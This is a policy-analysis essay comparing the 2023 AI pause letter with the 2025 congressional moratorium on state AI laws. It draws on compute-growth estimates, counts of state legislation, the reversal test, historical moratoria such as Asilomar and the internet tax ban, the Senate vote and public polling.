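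*Policy and Governance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI report, counts one state AI law passed in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024. If courts had applied the 2025 ban to nearly all of these laws, AI-specific state law would have returned to roughly where it was a decade earlier.

A grandfather clause would have prevented this, but it would also have worked against the supporters' other aim of uniform rules. State laws already differed in May 2025, and the clause would have preserved those differences for ten years. California, which had passed more AI laws than any other state, would have kept them all, while a state that had waited could not have enforced any of its own. Supporters who wanted uniform rules therefore needed to roll back existing laws, and could not also keep the law as it was.

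Even with a grandfather clause, Congress would have had to decide what to do about state laws that had passed but not yet taken effect, such as Colorado's. Colorado's law should start on schedule if the baseline is the law on the books, but not if the baseline is the rules companies had to follow in May 2025.

The Institute treated a model that was eight days old as part of the status quo, and the House was willing to suspend rights that Californians had approved five years earlier. Both choices favored AI products already on the market.

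### What six months of training adds up to

The cost of the pause can be put in numbers, at least for computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research institute that tracks the field, was updated in November 2026. It shows the computing power used to train frontier language models growing fivefold every year since 2020. Six months is half a year, so the growth that a six-month halt gives up is the square root of the annual factor:

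- At 5 times a year, √5 ≈ 2.2.
- At 4.5 times a year, √4.5 ≈ 2.1.

The lower rate is the midpoint of a range of 4 to 5 in Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, which uses data up to May 2024. At either rate, the largest training run at the end of the pause would have been a little under half the size it would have been without the pause.

The answer depends on which models one counts. For all notable language models since mid-2017, Epoch AI found growth of 9.5 times a year, which would make the loss a factor of 3.1. For the largest models of any kind since 2018, it found growth of 3.3 times a year if the data include two huge game-playing systems from DeepMind, which would make the loss a factor of 1.8. Epoch prefers the middle range because language models were catching up with the frontier until about 2020 and the game-playing systems were unusual.

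Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. On the fivefold trend, the largest models would have reached about 4.5 × 10²⁵ six months later. The next model to exceed GPT-4 in Epoch's estimates was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵, which came out nine months after GPT-4. Google was probably training it during the months the pause would have covered, so a six-month pause might have delayed one very large model, and perhaps a few others whose size is unknown.

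How long the loss lasted would have depended on what the labs did during the pause. If growth had then resumed at the old rate, the frontier would have stayed six months behind, and every later record run would have been smaller by the same factor of 2.2. But the letter did not ask anyone to stop buying chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023. A lab that kept buying through the summer could have started a much larger run in the autumn and made up most of the loss.

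That possibility weakens both camps' claims about a six-month pause. The benefits that Thierer and his co-authors feared losing would mostly have arrived a few months late. The Institute would have gained time to write safety protocols, but the size of models would then have jumped suddenly unless those protocols or a limit on computing power had prevented it.

A longer pause would have meant a much larger loss, because growth compounds. Training compute that grows fivefold a year grows 25-fold in two years. That is also the ratio between the compute used to train GPT-4 and that used for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The letter set no maximum length, so a lab could not have known whether it was being asked to give up a twofold increase or a 25-fold one.

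### Counting bills and counting laws

Supporters of the state-law moratorium could also cite a growth rate, that of state AI bills. In his April 2025 comments, Thierer reported that state legislators had introduced 743 AI bills in 2024 and more than 900 in the first three months of 2025. At that pace, they would have introduced about 3,600 by the end of the year, nearly five times as many as in 2024.

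They did not, because most state legislatures finish their sessions by July and bills are introduced early. MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, gives a final count of 1,208 bills for 2025 in *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, almost double its 2024 count of 634. Its 2024 count is about a hundred below Thierer's because trackers differ on what makes a bill an AI bill.

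Legislators introduced many more AI bills but passed a smaller share of them, 12 percent instead of 16, so the number of new laws grew more slowly, from 99 to 144. It may have started to fall in 2026. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025.

| What is counted | Earlier figure | Later figure | Apparent trend |
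|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced (Thierer) | 743 in all of 2024 | Over 900 in January–March 2025 | Nearly 5 times the earlier pace |
| Bills introduced (MultiState) | 634 in 2024 | 1,208 in 2025 | Up 91 percent |
| Laws enacted (MultiState) | 99 in 2024 | 144 in 2025 | Up 45 percent |
| Laws enacted by 1 July (Brennen) | 121 in 2025 | 109 in 2026 | Down 10 percent |

Even the count of laws overstates the burden on AI companies. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 136 laws that states had passed by late November, including laws that set up study groups, fund AI education or protect a "right to compute". It finds that only 26 of the 136, or 19 percent, placed requirements on private companies that develop or use AI, and that four of those 26 put broad requirements on developers. Almost half of the 136 dealt with deepfakes. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*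 uses a narrower definition, bills that could affect private-sector AI, and finds 210 bills, 20 of which legislatures passed.

Supporters of the 2025 moratorium sometimes counted bills as laws. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* quotes Thierer on a patchwork of "over 1,000 AI-related laws", but almost all of these were bills. The same article puts the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100, which is far closer to the true number but looks low, given that Stanford counts 131 passed in 2024 alone.

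Bills are worth watching because a company planning a product has to think about next year's rules. Bullock, who opposed the moratorium, accepts that early regulation of a new technology can lock in bad rules. But the number of bills measures how busy legislatures are, and most bills die. Anyone who claims to be protecting the existing legal order from a flood of new law needs to count the laws that passed.

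The size of training runs grew fivefold a year, faster than any of the full-year legal counts. But doubling the number of bills is so different from doubling the size of a training run that comparing their growth rates cannot show which was moving too fast.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord designed a test for people who want to leave things as they are. They noticed that many people who thought it would be bad to raise human intelligence also thought it would be bad to lower it, which committed them to the view that the present level is about the best available. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because a quantity that can take many values usually has only a few at which a small change in either direction makes things worse.

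Under the reversal test, anyone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad has to consider the opposite change. If that also seems bad, they have to explain why the present point is best. If they can't, they may have status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. Psychologists have found this bias in many experiments.

The test does not show that leaving things alone is a mistake. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States and the metric system. Metric units are better, but switching might cost more than it is worth. Risk can also be a good reason to leave things alone, if the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a change can turn out better than expected.

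Neither camp has to explain its position on most of the four baselines, because each wants change in one direction. The Institute wants slower frontier development and stronger AI law, while Thierer wants faster development and weaker AI-specific state law. He offered the learning period only as a second choice to full preemption. The rollback in the House text contradicts the claim that the moratorium would have left the law unchanged, but it is also good evidence that the moratorium's supporters were not simply attached to existing law.

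The Institute does have to explain why the best stopping point was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days before the letter. It opposed training anything more powerful but did not ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 itself. The disruption of withdrawing it is a weak explanation, since few people could have come to depend on it in that time.

Risk is a better reason for drawing the line at GPT-4. People could already test GPT-4 and see roughly what it did, while a larger model might do irreversible damage. To satisfy Bostrom and Ord, the Institute has to hold that the next model's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. That could be wrong, but it is a claim about AI, not a preference for keeping things as they were in March 2023. The Institute would let capability rise once developers could show that more powerful systems were safe. If it had written the letter in 2021, the same rule would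 have put the line at GPT-3 and stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.

Thierer faces the question over generally applicable law, because he opposed adding AI-specific rules to it but did not propose repealing consumer protection or civil rights law. He could borrow an answer that Bostrom and Ord accept for some features of the human body, such as the ratio of heart size to body size. That ratio is probably close to the best, because natural selection would have removed a worse one. Courts and legislatures have similarly spent many decades adjusting the general law to real disputes.

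Bostrom and Ord add that this kind of answer fails when the environment has changed. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce but harms them now that it is plentiful. Thierer's opponents would say that AI has changed the environment in which courts developed the general law, for instance because rejected job applicants cannot sue over a score they never learn about. So his answer depends on whether harms from AI are similar enough to older harms for the old remedies to work. That too is a claim about AI, and someone could hold it whatever the law was in 2025.

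In a second version of the test, Bostrom and Ord imagine that an outside event changes the quantity and ask whether people would want to change it back. Suppose an earthquake slowed frontier training by destroying half the world's capacity to make AI chips. Thierer would presumably want the factories rebuilt as fast as possible, while the Institute would presumably welcome the delay and want training to stay slow after they reopened. Or suppose a federal court struck down every AI-specific state law. The Institute would want the states or Congress to replace them, and Thierer would not. In each case, both camps would keep their view of what is best after the status quo had changed.

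The test can clear people of one bias, but it can't show that they are right about AI. Clarke (2016) argues in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one of the ways to answer it. Bostrom and Ord say that it is less conclusive for very large changes, which an open-ended halt and a ten-year ban both were.

The test also covers only arguments about consequences, so it does not apply to the governors' argument, which rested on the states' right to legislate.

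## Whether earlier moratoria support either side

Both camps cited earlier moratoria to support their case. The Future of Life Institute pointed to biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974. Thierer pointed to two acts of Congress, one on internet taxes and one on private spaceflight. How much these examples help either side depends on how much each one stopped, what it left alone and how it ended.

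### The pause on recombinant DNA

In its FAQ on the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute answered the question of precedent with "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA." Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could insert it into a bacterium, which would then copy it. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria. An engineered strain that escaped might therefore have spread antibiotic resistance, or perhaps genes that cause cancer.

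Scientists doing recombinant DNA research were the first to worry about its risks. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the biochemist Paul Berg put off his own experiments after a colleague warned that genes from a tumor virus might get into *E. coli*. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside a bacterium. Berg and his colleagues also wanted scientists to think hard before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop.

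The Institute wrote that scientists "had halted experiments using recombinant DNA technology", which makes the halt sound broader than it was. The narrower halt is the better precedent, because the pause letter also targeted a small part of its field. The biologists accepted the burden of proof that the Institute wanted to put on AI labs. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would have to wait. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine.

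The 1974 letter set no date for resuming. Its signers wanted the deferral to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which took place at the Asilomar conference center in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media.

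The participants had to decide whether the pause "should end". According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards matched to its estimated risk. They set out four levels of containment, ranging from lab coats and no eating at the bench to airlocks and showers on the way out. Riskier experiments would also use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, which some participants began designing in unscheduled workshops during the conference. They left a few experiments on hold, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

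The general pause had lasted seven months, close to the six that the Institute asked for. Binding rules came only in July 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued its guidelines. The conference asked scientists to treat its statement as a guide until then. So the case supports the Institute's hope that a short pause could get safety rules started, even if it could not finish them.

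Asilomar supports the Institute's safety standard much less. According to the Asilomar statement, few participants, if any, thought the method "free from any risk". They asked for containment that matched their best estimate of the danger, which they expected to revise. If they had required safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard in the pause letter, they could hardly have finished in seven months. They could also borrow precautions from laboratories that already handled deadly germs, whereas nobody in 2023 had a similarly tested way to contain an AI system more capable than any yet built.

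The biologists also had more control over the work. The signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had carried out some of the experiments that caused the alarm. The NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withhold money from anyone who ignored its guidelines. The Future of Life Institute trained no frontier models and funded none of the leading labs. This difference is probably a large part of why the biologists' pause held and the AI pause never began.

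Opponents of the AI pause can find some support in what happened after the 1974 pause. Within a few years, experience with engineered genes showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH loosened its rules. Some scientists had objected to the caution from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told a meeting in 1973 that safety precautions would delay cancer research and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". But the National Library of Medicine reports that the pause slowed progress only briefly and that the scientists' caution did much to calm the public. Biologists in 1974 also had no way of knowing that the hazard was small. The case shows that a pause can do little harm to research, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous enough to need one.

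### Cloning and germline editing

The pause letter does not mention the 1975 conference. In a footnote, the Future of Life Institute named human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as cases where society had "hit pause". Germline modification means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change.

*Trust in Science* compares the debate over editing the human germline with the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA. In both, scientists talked informally, published a call to ban certain uses of the technology, and then held a larger conference. The scientists who met at Asilomar in the 1970s allowed most of the work to resume, but many countries still forbid cloning people and creating gene-edited babies, with no end date. He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court later sent him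 to prison.

These are precedents for a prohibition, so they fit the Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence better than the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause. They were also easier to sustain, because few companies were competing to sell cloned or edited children, whereas the AI labs were already selling products built on their largest models.

### The moratorium on internet taxes

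The better of Thierer's two precedents is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, because it restrained the states while a new industry grew. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016), the act barred states and cities for three years from putting new taxes on internet access or taxing online sales at a higher rate than other sales. It also barred two states from taxing the same sale unless one gave credit for the other's tax. A state could still tax a book bought online at the same rate as a book bought in a shop. The House text on AI similarly exempted laws that treat AI like comparable systems.

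Frazier and Thierer are right that Congress did not replace the state taxes with a federal one. But the act covered only taxes, so it did not stop states from writing privacy or fraud rules specifically for websites. An equivalent act for AI would have banned special taxes on chatbots without affecting laws on deepfakes, hiring tools and frontier models.

Congress also protected existing taxes, whereas the House text did not protect existing AI laws. A grandfather clause let 13 states keep taxing internet access because they had imposed and enforced their taxes before October 1998. The act set up a commission on electronic commerce, and in 2004 Congress ordered a study of how the moratorium affected state revenue and the spread of broadband.

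The moratorium was set for three years but remained temporary for more than 17. Congress extended it eight times, once for only 11 days, and the last five extensions all came in 2014 and 2015, mostly inside government spending bills. President Obama signed the law that made it permanent on 24 February 2016. Mondaq's *President Obama Signs Legislation Making Internet Tax Freedom Act Permanent* notes that the same law phased out the grandfather clause by 30 June 2020, ending the taxes that Congress had promised in 1998 to leave alone. Seven states were still collecting those taxes, worth a combined $563 million a year according to one survey.

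### The learning period for spaceflight

Thierer's other precedent has the same name as his proposal. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft. The ban, which officials call a "learning period", was supposed to last eight years. SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period* explains that Congress expected commercial passenger flights to begin soon and wanted to see enough of them to judge which rules they needed.

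The ban applies to a federal agency, and federal law still lets states add stricter launch rules that are consistent with it. The House, by contrast, would have restrained the states on AI and left federal agencies free to act. Thierer's original proposal, which covered both levels of government, is closer to the spaceflight law than the bill he later supported.

The people at risk are different too, because spaceflight passengers agree to the risk and an applicant rejected by an AI hiring tool has not. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) explains that companies must tell passengers in writing about the dangers and that the government has not certified the vehicle. The FAA can still regulate to protect people on the ground.

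The spaceflight law also has an exception for harm. If a design or practice kills or seriously injures someone on board, or comes close to doing so, the FAA may write a rule. That condition was met once, in 2014, when a Virgin Galactic craft broke up on a test flight and one crew member died. The FAA chose not to issue a rule, and the accident investigators did not recommend one. A similar exception in the House text would have let states respond to proven harm from AI, which Thierer had said in 2023 that legislators should do.

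The flights came more slowly than Congress expected, and Congress kept extending the ban. SpaceNews reports that the extensions ran from months to several years, as companies argued that they still lacked the experience to develop best practices. By 2023 the FAA thought the country was "ready for the sunset of the moratorium". In an independent assessment that Congress had requested, the research organization RAND also recommended letting the ban lapse. The industry's advisory committee to the FAA disagreed and said that readiness "could take decades". In December 2024 Congress extended the ban again, to January 2028.

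RAND also did not find that the ban itself had helped the industry develop voluntary safety standards or become ready for regulation, which weakens the case for a learning period. The FAA suspected that companies had published so few standards partly because there were no rules to design them around. Companies were also reluctant to share data on accidents and near misses with competitors, and the ban gave them little reason to do so.

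### Preemption that deregulates

Neither of Thierer's precedents involved a ban on a whole field of state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which Frazier and Thierer also cite, comes closer in one respect, since Congress deliberately displaced state rules without replacing them with federal ones. It stopped the states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and cut back federal regulation of the same things because it had decided that competition would serve passengers better.

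Bullock accepts the example but still calls the 2025 moratorium unprecedented, mainly because of its breadth. By 1978 governments had regulated air travel for decades, and Congress knew which rules it was removing. Congress left in place state laws on airport zoning, the licensing of pilots and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. It would not have considered a ban on "any" state law regulating airplanes, worded like the ban on AI laws. Bullock had found comparably broad preemption only alongside extensive federal regulation, as with medical devices, where states may not add requirements that differ from the federal ones.

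Bullock also distinguishes deregulating from waiting to regulate. Congress concluded in 1978 that no government should set air fares. Most supporters of the 2025 moratorium did not claim that AI should go unregulated, and said that a federal framework would come later. So they could not rely on the airline act's reasoning, even though the legal device was the same.

In their history for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress seldom preempts state laws without a federal replacement and rarely preempts an entire policy area. Food labeling is a typical case. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own nutrition labels, and manufacturers asked Congress for one national rule. State leaders feared it would be weak. Congress wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

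Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for preemption is after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. Supporters of the moratorium could say 2025 was that time. But companies in the earlier cases usually accepted a federal rule in exchange for uniformity, while the 2025 bill required nothing of AI companies in return.

A lack of precedent does not make a law bad. Congress had no precedent when it first regulated air fares, and AI may be unusual enough to need an unusual law. Bullock's better argument is that legislators can't know early on how to divide authority over a new technology. American cities were the first to regulate electric power, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress took charge of wholesale sales across state lines while leaving retail sales to the states. Nobody could have worked out that division in the 1880s,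 when electricity traveled only a few miles from the generator. If Congress had barred the states from regulating electricity then, the federal government would have had to license every electrician.

### Whether early rules become permanent

The main reply is that waiting also has drawbacks because, as Dickinson and Frazier argued, early rules are hard to undo. A SpaceX executive used this argument to defend the spaceflight ban, warning that premature safety rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage". Bullock concedes that such lock-in happens and strengthens the case for early preemption. Because Congress is divided, it may also find it harder than it once did to remove bad state laws one at a time.

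Bullock answers that state AI laws did not yet significantly burden companies, and that a bad state law creates support for overriding it. Colorado's AI law had helped the campaign for preemption even before the law took effect. A total ban on state laws could also backfire on the industry if serious harms went unaddressed and the public then demanded much harsher rules.

The historical cases are mixed on lock-in. The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines within a few years, but they were not statutes, and it had written them to be amended as evidence came in. Several of the 13 states with internet access taxes repealed them voluntarily. The others kept theirs until Congress stepped in, as the lock-in argument predicts for a rule that brings in money. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can also slow an industry down for decades. Critics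 say the agencies that oversee nuclear power and medicines have done this.

### What "temporary" has meant

| | Recombinant DNA pause | Internet tax moratorium | Spaceflight learning period |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped** | Two types of experiment | New state and local taxes on internet access; multiple or discriminatory taxes on online sales | New federal rules for the safety of people on board |
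| **What continued** | All other research | Existing access taxes in 13 states, until 2020 at the latest; all other state law | Rules protecting the public; informed consent; rules in response to serious accidents |
| **Planned length** | Until scientists had assessed or contained the hazards | 3 years | 8 years |
| **Actual length** | 7 months for most of the work | Over 17 years, then permanent | 23 years, if it ends in 2028 |
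| **What ended it** | Agreement on safeguards | Nothing | Nothing so far |

The pause that ended had a condition attached, and the two moratoria that Congress renewed had end dates. But a condition doesn't always bring a moratorium to an end. Many scientists would allow germline editing once it was safe and society broadly agreed, and that condition has kept it off limits for years.

A likelier explanation is who wanted each moratorium to end. The biologists were holding up their own work, so they had good reason to agree on safeguards quickly. Internet providers benefited from the ban on taxes, and space companies from the ban on rules, so they had reason to ask for more time whenever a deadline approached. SpaceNews describes the 2024 extension as a priority for the space industry.

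During a pause, the AI labs would have been in the biologists' position, because they would have wanted to start training again. They might have agreed on workable safeguards, as at Asilomar, and resumed after roughly six months. If they had required proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, the pause could have lasted much longer, as the moratorium on germline editing has. The letter's wording, "at least 6 months," allowed for either outcome. Any lab could also have ended a voluntary pause by withdrawing from it, which it could not do with an act of Congress.

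The state-law moratorium would have put AI companies in the position of the internet providers. They would have had ten years to get used to operating without most AI-specific state laws, and a strong reason to ask Congress for an extension. Supporters can fairly reply that Congress extended the spaceflight ban because there were so few flights to learn from, whereas hundreds of millions of people were already using AI in 2025. But the internet had many users too, and Congress still renewed the tax moratorium eight times.

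Renewals can be useful. Congress used the 2004 extension of the tax moratorium to cover a newer type of broadband connection and to let states tax internet phone calls. A short first term makes legislators review the law while they can still correct it. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist three years before he wrote, and suggests that two might work for narrow categories of state law. Under the House text, Congress would not have had to vote again until 2035, and judging by the two acts Thierer chose as precedents, it would probably then have extended the moratorium.

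## What the Senate vote and the polls show

The Senate's 99–1 vote to remove the state-law moratorium is a misleading measure of opposition to it, because many of the Republicans who voted for removal had been ready to keep the provision a day earlier. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the result proof of "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok". Polls are better evidence of which default people accept. In polls, more people supported a pause on AI development than opposed it, and more people opposed a ban on state AI laws than supported it, but most of the groups that paid for the polls on state laws had already taken a side.

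### From the deal to the vote

Once the parliamentarian had cleared the provision under the Byrd rule, its opponents needed the votes to remove it. Axios calculated in late June that this would take every Democrat and four Republicans. Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already signed a letter asking the Senate majority leader to take it out. The Texas Tribune also counted Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the strongest opponents.

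Blackburn was open to some moratoriums. According to The Daily BS (2025), she had proposed a two-year pause, which Ted Cruz dismissed. On Sunday 29 June, the two announced their five-year compromise.

Both left and right attacked the deal. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, report that 140 mostly left-leaning groups signed a letter against it, and that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said he had phoned Blackburn to argue for striking the moratorium. Large technology companies and two White House technology advisers, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, were on the other side, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). By Monday night Blackburn had left the deal and joined Maria Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole section. The deletion also removed the $500 million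 for AI infrastructure, according to Communications Daily.

The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments to the budget bill. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that Cruz withdrew the compromise, said that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested a voice vote. In a voice vote, senators call out yes or no together, and nobody records names or totals. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead, which produced the 99–1 count. A voice vote would also have removed the moratorium.

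Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it. Perrigo and Chow quote someone with knowledge of the matter who thought Tillis may have voted that way by mistake.

### How close it might have been

A rough count of committed opponents gives a much narrower result. Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson had come out against the provision, and Susan Collins of Maine co-sponsored the amendment to remove it. If all 47 Democrats had joined these five and every other Republican had voted to keep the moratorium, it would have lost by 52 to 48.

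If Blackburn had stuck to the deal, the same count would have been 51 to 49, and the softer text might have won over one or two others. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily". That looks too confident, but one of his opponents, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, also said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

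The other Republicans had little reason to vote for a provision that was about to lose, since campaign opponents could have described that vote as one against child-safety laws. Their leaders also wanted to finish the budget bill, which passed later that day by 51 to 50 with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy.

Other votes that night support the narrower estimate. Senators split 48 to 52 on a Medicaid amendment shortly before the AI vote and 47 to 53 on a clean-energy amendment right after it. Near-unanimous votes can also have little practical effect. During the same session, Joni Ernst of Iowa reminded colleagues that the Senate had once voted 100 to 0 for a proposal like hers to end unemployment payments to millionaires, but that it never became law.

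Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, concluded from the margin that a separate moratorium bill would be "dead on arrival". The prediction would have been reasonable even without the 99 votes, because a separate bill would have needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, more than the Republicans had.

### The reasons senators gave

Some senators were defending laws already in force. Cantwell said after the vote that "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws". Her office had listed laws it thought the moratorium would block. Some were decades old, such as Arkansas's 1981 restrictions on automatic dialing machines in telemarketing. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, worried about the moratorium's effect on the AI law his state had just passed. Axios (2025) reports that several Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI rules.

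Blackburn came closest to defending the states' power to make new laws. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, she describes states responding first to a new problem, and Congress later choosing among their solutions, as "how our federal, constitutional government is supposed to work". Much like the governors' argument, this is a claim about how things normally work. But she also wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety, privacy and AI copies of people's voices, and to preempt state law when it did. She objected to Congress preempting state law before it had passed those laws.

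Most of the other reasons had little to do with any status quo. On the floor, Blackburn talked about protecting children online and performers' names, images and likenesses. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to technology billionaires. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, had complained on 3 June that the House bill banned state regulation without "any plan to address the risk", according to the Congressional Record's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). The Markup reports that Republican dissenters in Congress also raised deepfakes and jobs. These are arguments that AI does harm and should be regulated, and they would apply equally in a country where no state had passed an AI law.

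Some Republicans did not want to put their states' broadband grants at risk. A senator could vote to strike the provision for that reason alone, without having a view on AI.

We can learn something from the vote about two of the baselines, existing state laws and the power to pass new ones, but almost nothing about the rate of AI development, because the senators who voted to strike the ban did not have to decide whether labs should slow down. Cruz and Markey voted the same way, though they would probably disagree about nearly every later AI bill.

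### What the pollsters asked

Polls on the pause began within two weeks of the letter. YouGov (2023) asked more than 20,000 Americans one question, then tested three versions of it on a smaller sample a few days later. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, followed with a version meant to be more neutral.

Organizations with a stake in the outcome sponsored the main polls on the state-law moratorium. Common Sense Media, which campaigned against it, commissioned one from the polling firm Echelon Insights. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank whose scholars had criticized the measure, published *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. Morning Consult conducted the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) for TechNet, a technology industry group.

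| Poll | Sample | Proposal put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YouGov, 3 April 2023** | 20,810 adults | "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after a description of the pause letter | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| **YouGov, 7–11 April 2023** | 1,000 adult citizens, split at random into three groups | The same pause, with no description of the letter | 57% support, 22% oppose |
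| | | The same pause, with the original description | 61% support, 19% oppose |
| | | The same pause, with the original description and a reply from critics | 60% support, 20% oppose |
| **Rethink Priorities, April 2023** | 2,444 adults | A pause on some AI research, with technology leaders on both sides | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| **Echelon Insights, May 2025** | 1,022 voters | A moratorium on state-level AI regulation | Nearly 60% oppose |
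| **Morning Consult for TechNet, 3–4 June 2025** | 2,065 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or 50 states "mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% state |
| **Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, 18 June 2025** | 763 people who voted in 2024 | "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 18% support, 55% oppose |

More people supported the pause than opposed it in every version, including those that gave the critics' side. The differences in support among YouGov's three wordings are too small to mean much. The largest was four points, and each figure could be off by five points or more because each group had only about 330 people.

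The context of the question seems to have mattered more than its wording. With the original description, support was 69 percent in the first poll and 61 percent in the second. People in the first poll had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, while those in the second had answered questions about several ways humanity might end. YouGov also interviewed the first group soon after the letter came out, so the news may explain some of the difference.

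Support for the pause was broad but probably not deep. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 48 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31 percent expected the reverse. About 72 percent worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. Many people therefore supported pausing a technology that they liked and seldom worried about. Six months may have sounded like a short wait, and YouGov's questions did not mention any specific benefit that a pause would delay. Rethink Priorities warned that on such an unfamiliar topic people may give "pseudo-opinions", answers made up on the spot.

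In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors caution, 49 percent supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25 percent opposed it, according to AI Impacts. That is close to the Rethink Priorities result, so the word "enforced" may have had little effect. A compulsory pause may still have less support than a voluntary one, but nobody appears to have asked the same sample about both.

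Questions about speed produced a larger majority. The Benton Institute reports that in an August 2023 poll by the same group, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent preferred to speed it up. Slowing down is much vaguer than stopping, and a voter could favor it while opposing the pause letter.

### Pause, ban or protection

Pollsters varied their wording more for the state-law moratorium than for the pause. The Institute for Family Studies asked about legislation that would "block" states, which makes the proposal sound like an obstruction. Its question also left out supporters' reasons, such as competition with China and the patchwork of state laws. A fairer question would have included those reasons and also mentioned that Congress was offering no federal rules in return.

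Common Sense Media's poll shows how much mentioning children can change the result. Nearly three in five voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70 percent said that Congress should not prohibit state rules because doing so could roll back protections for children and teenagers. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that 81 percent agreed with a statement specifically about states' own laws on children's safety and privacy. The last two figures measure support for protecting children more than opposition to the bill. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, which would raise the 81 percent further.

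TechNet's poll had the opposite slant. Its question offered one national policy or 50 state ones, with no option for "unsure". In later questions, TechNet told respondents that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year and called the result a "fragmented system". After nine questions, most of them favorable to the industry's position, support for a national policy had risen only slightly, from 71 to 76 percent, so the preference for national rules was probably real.

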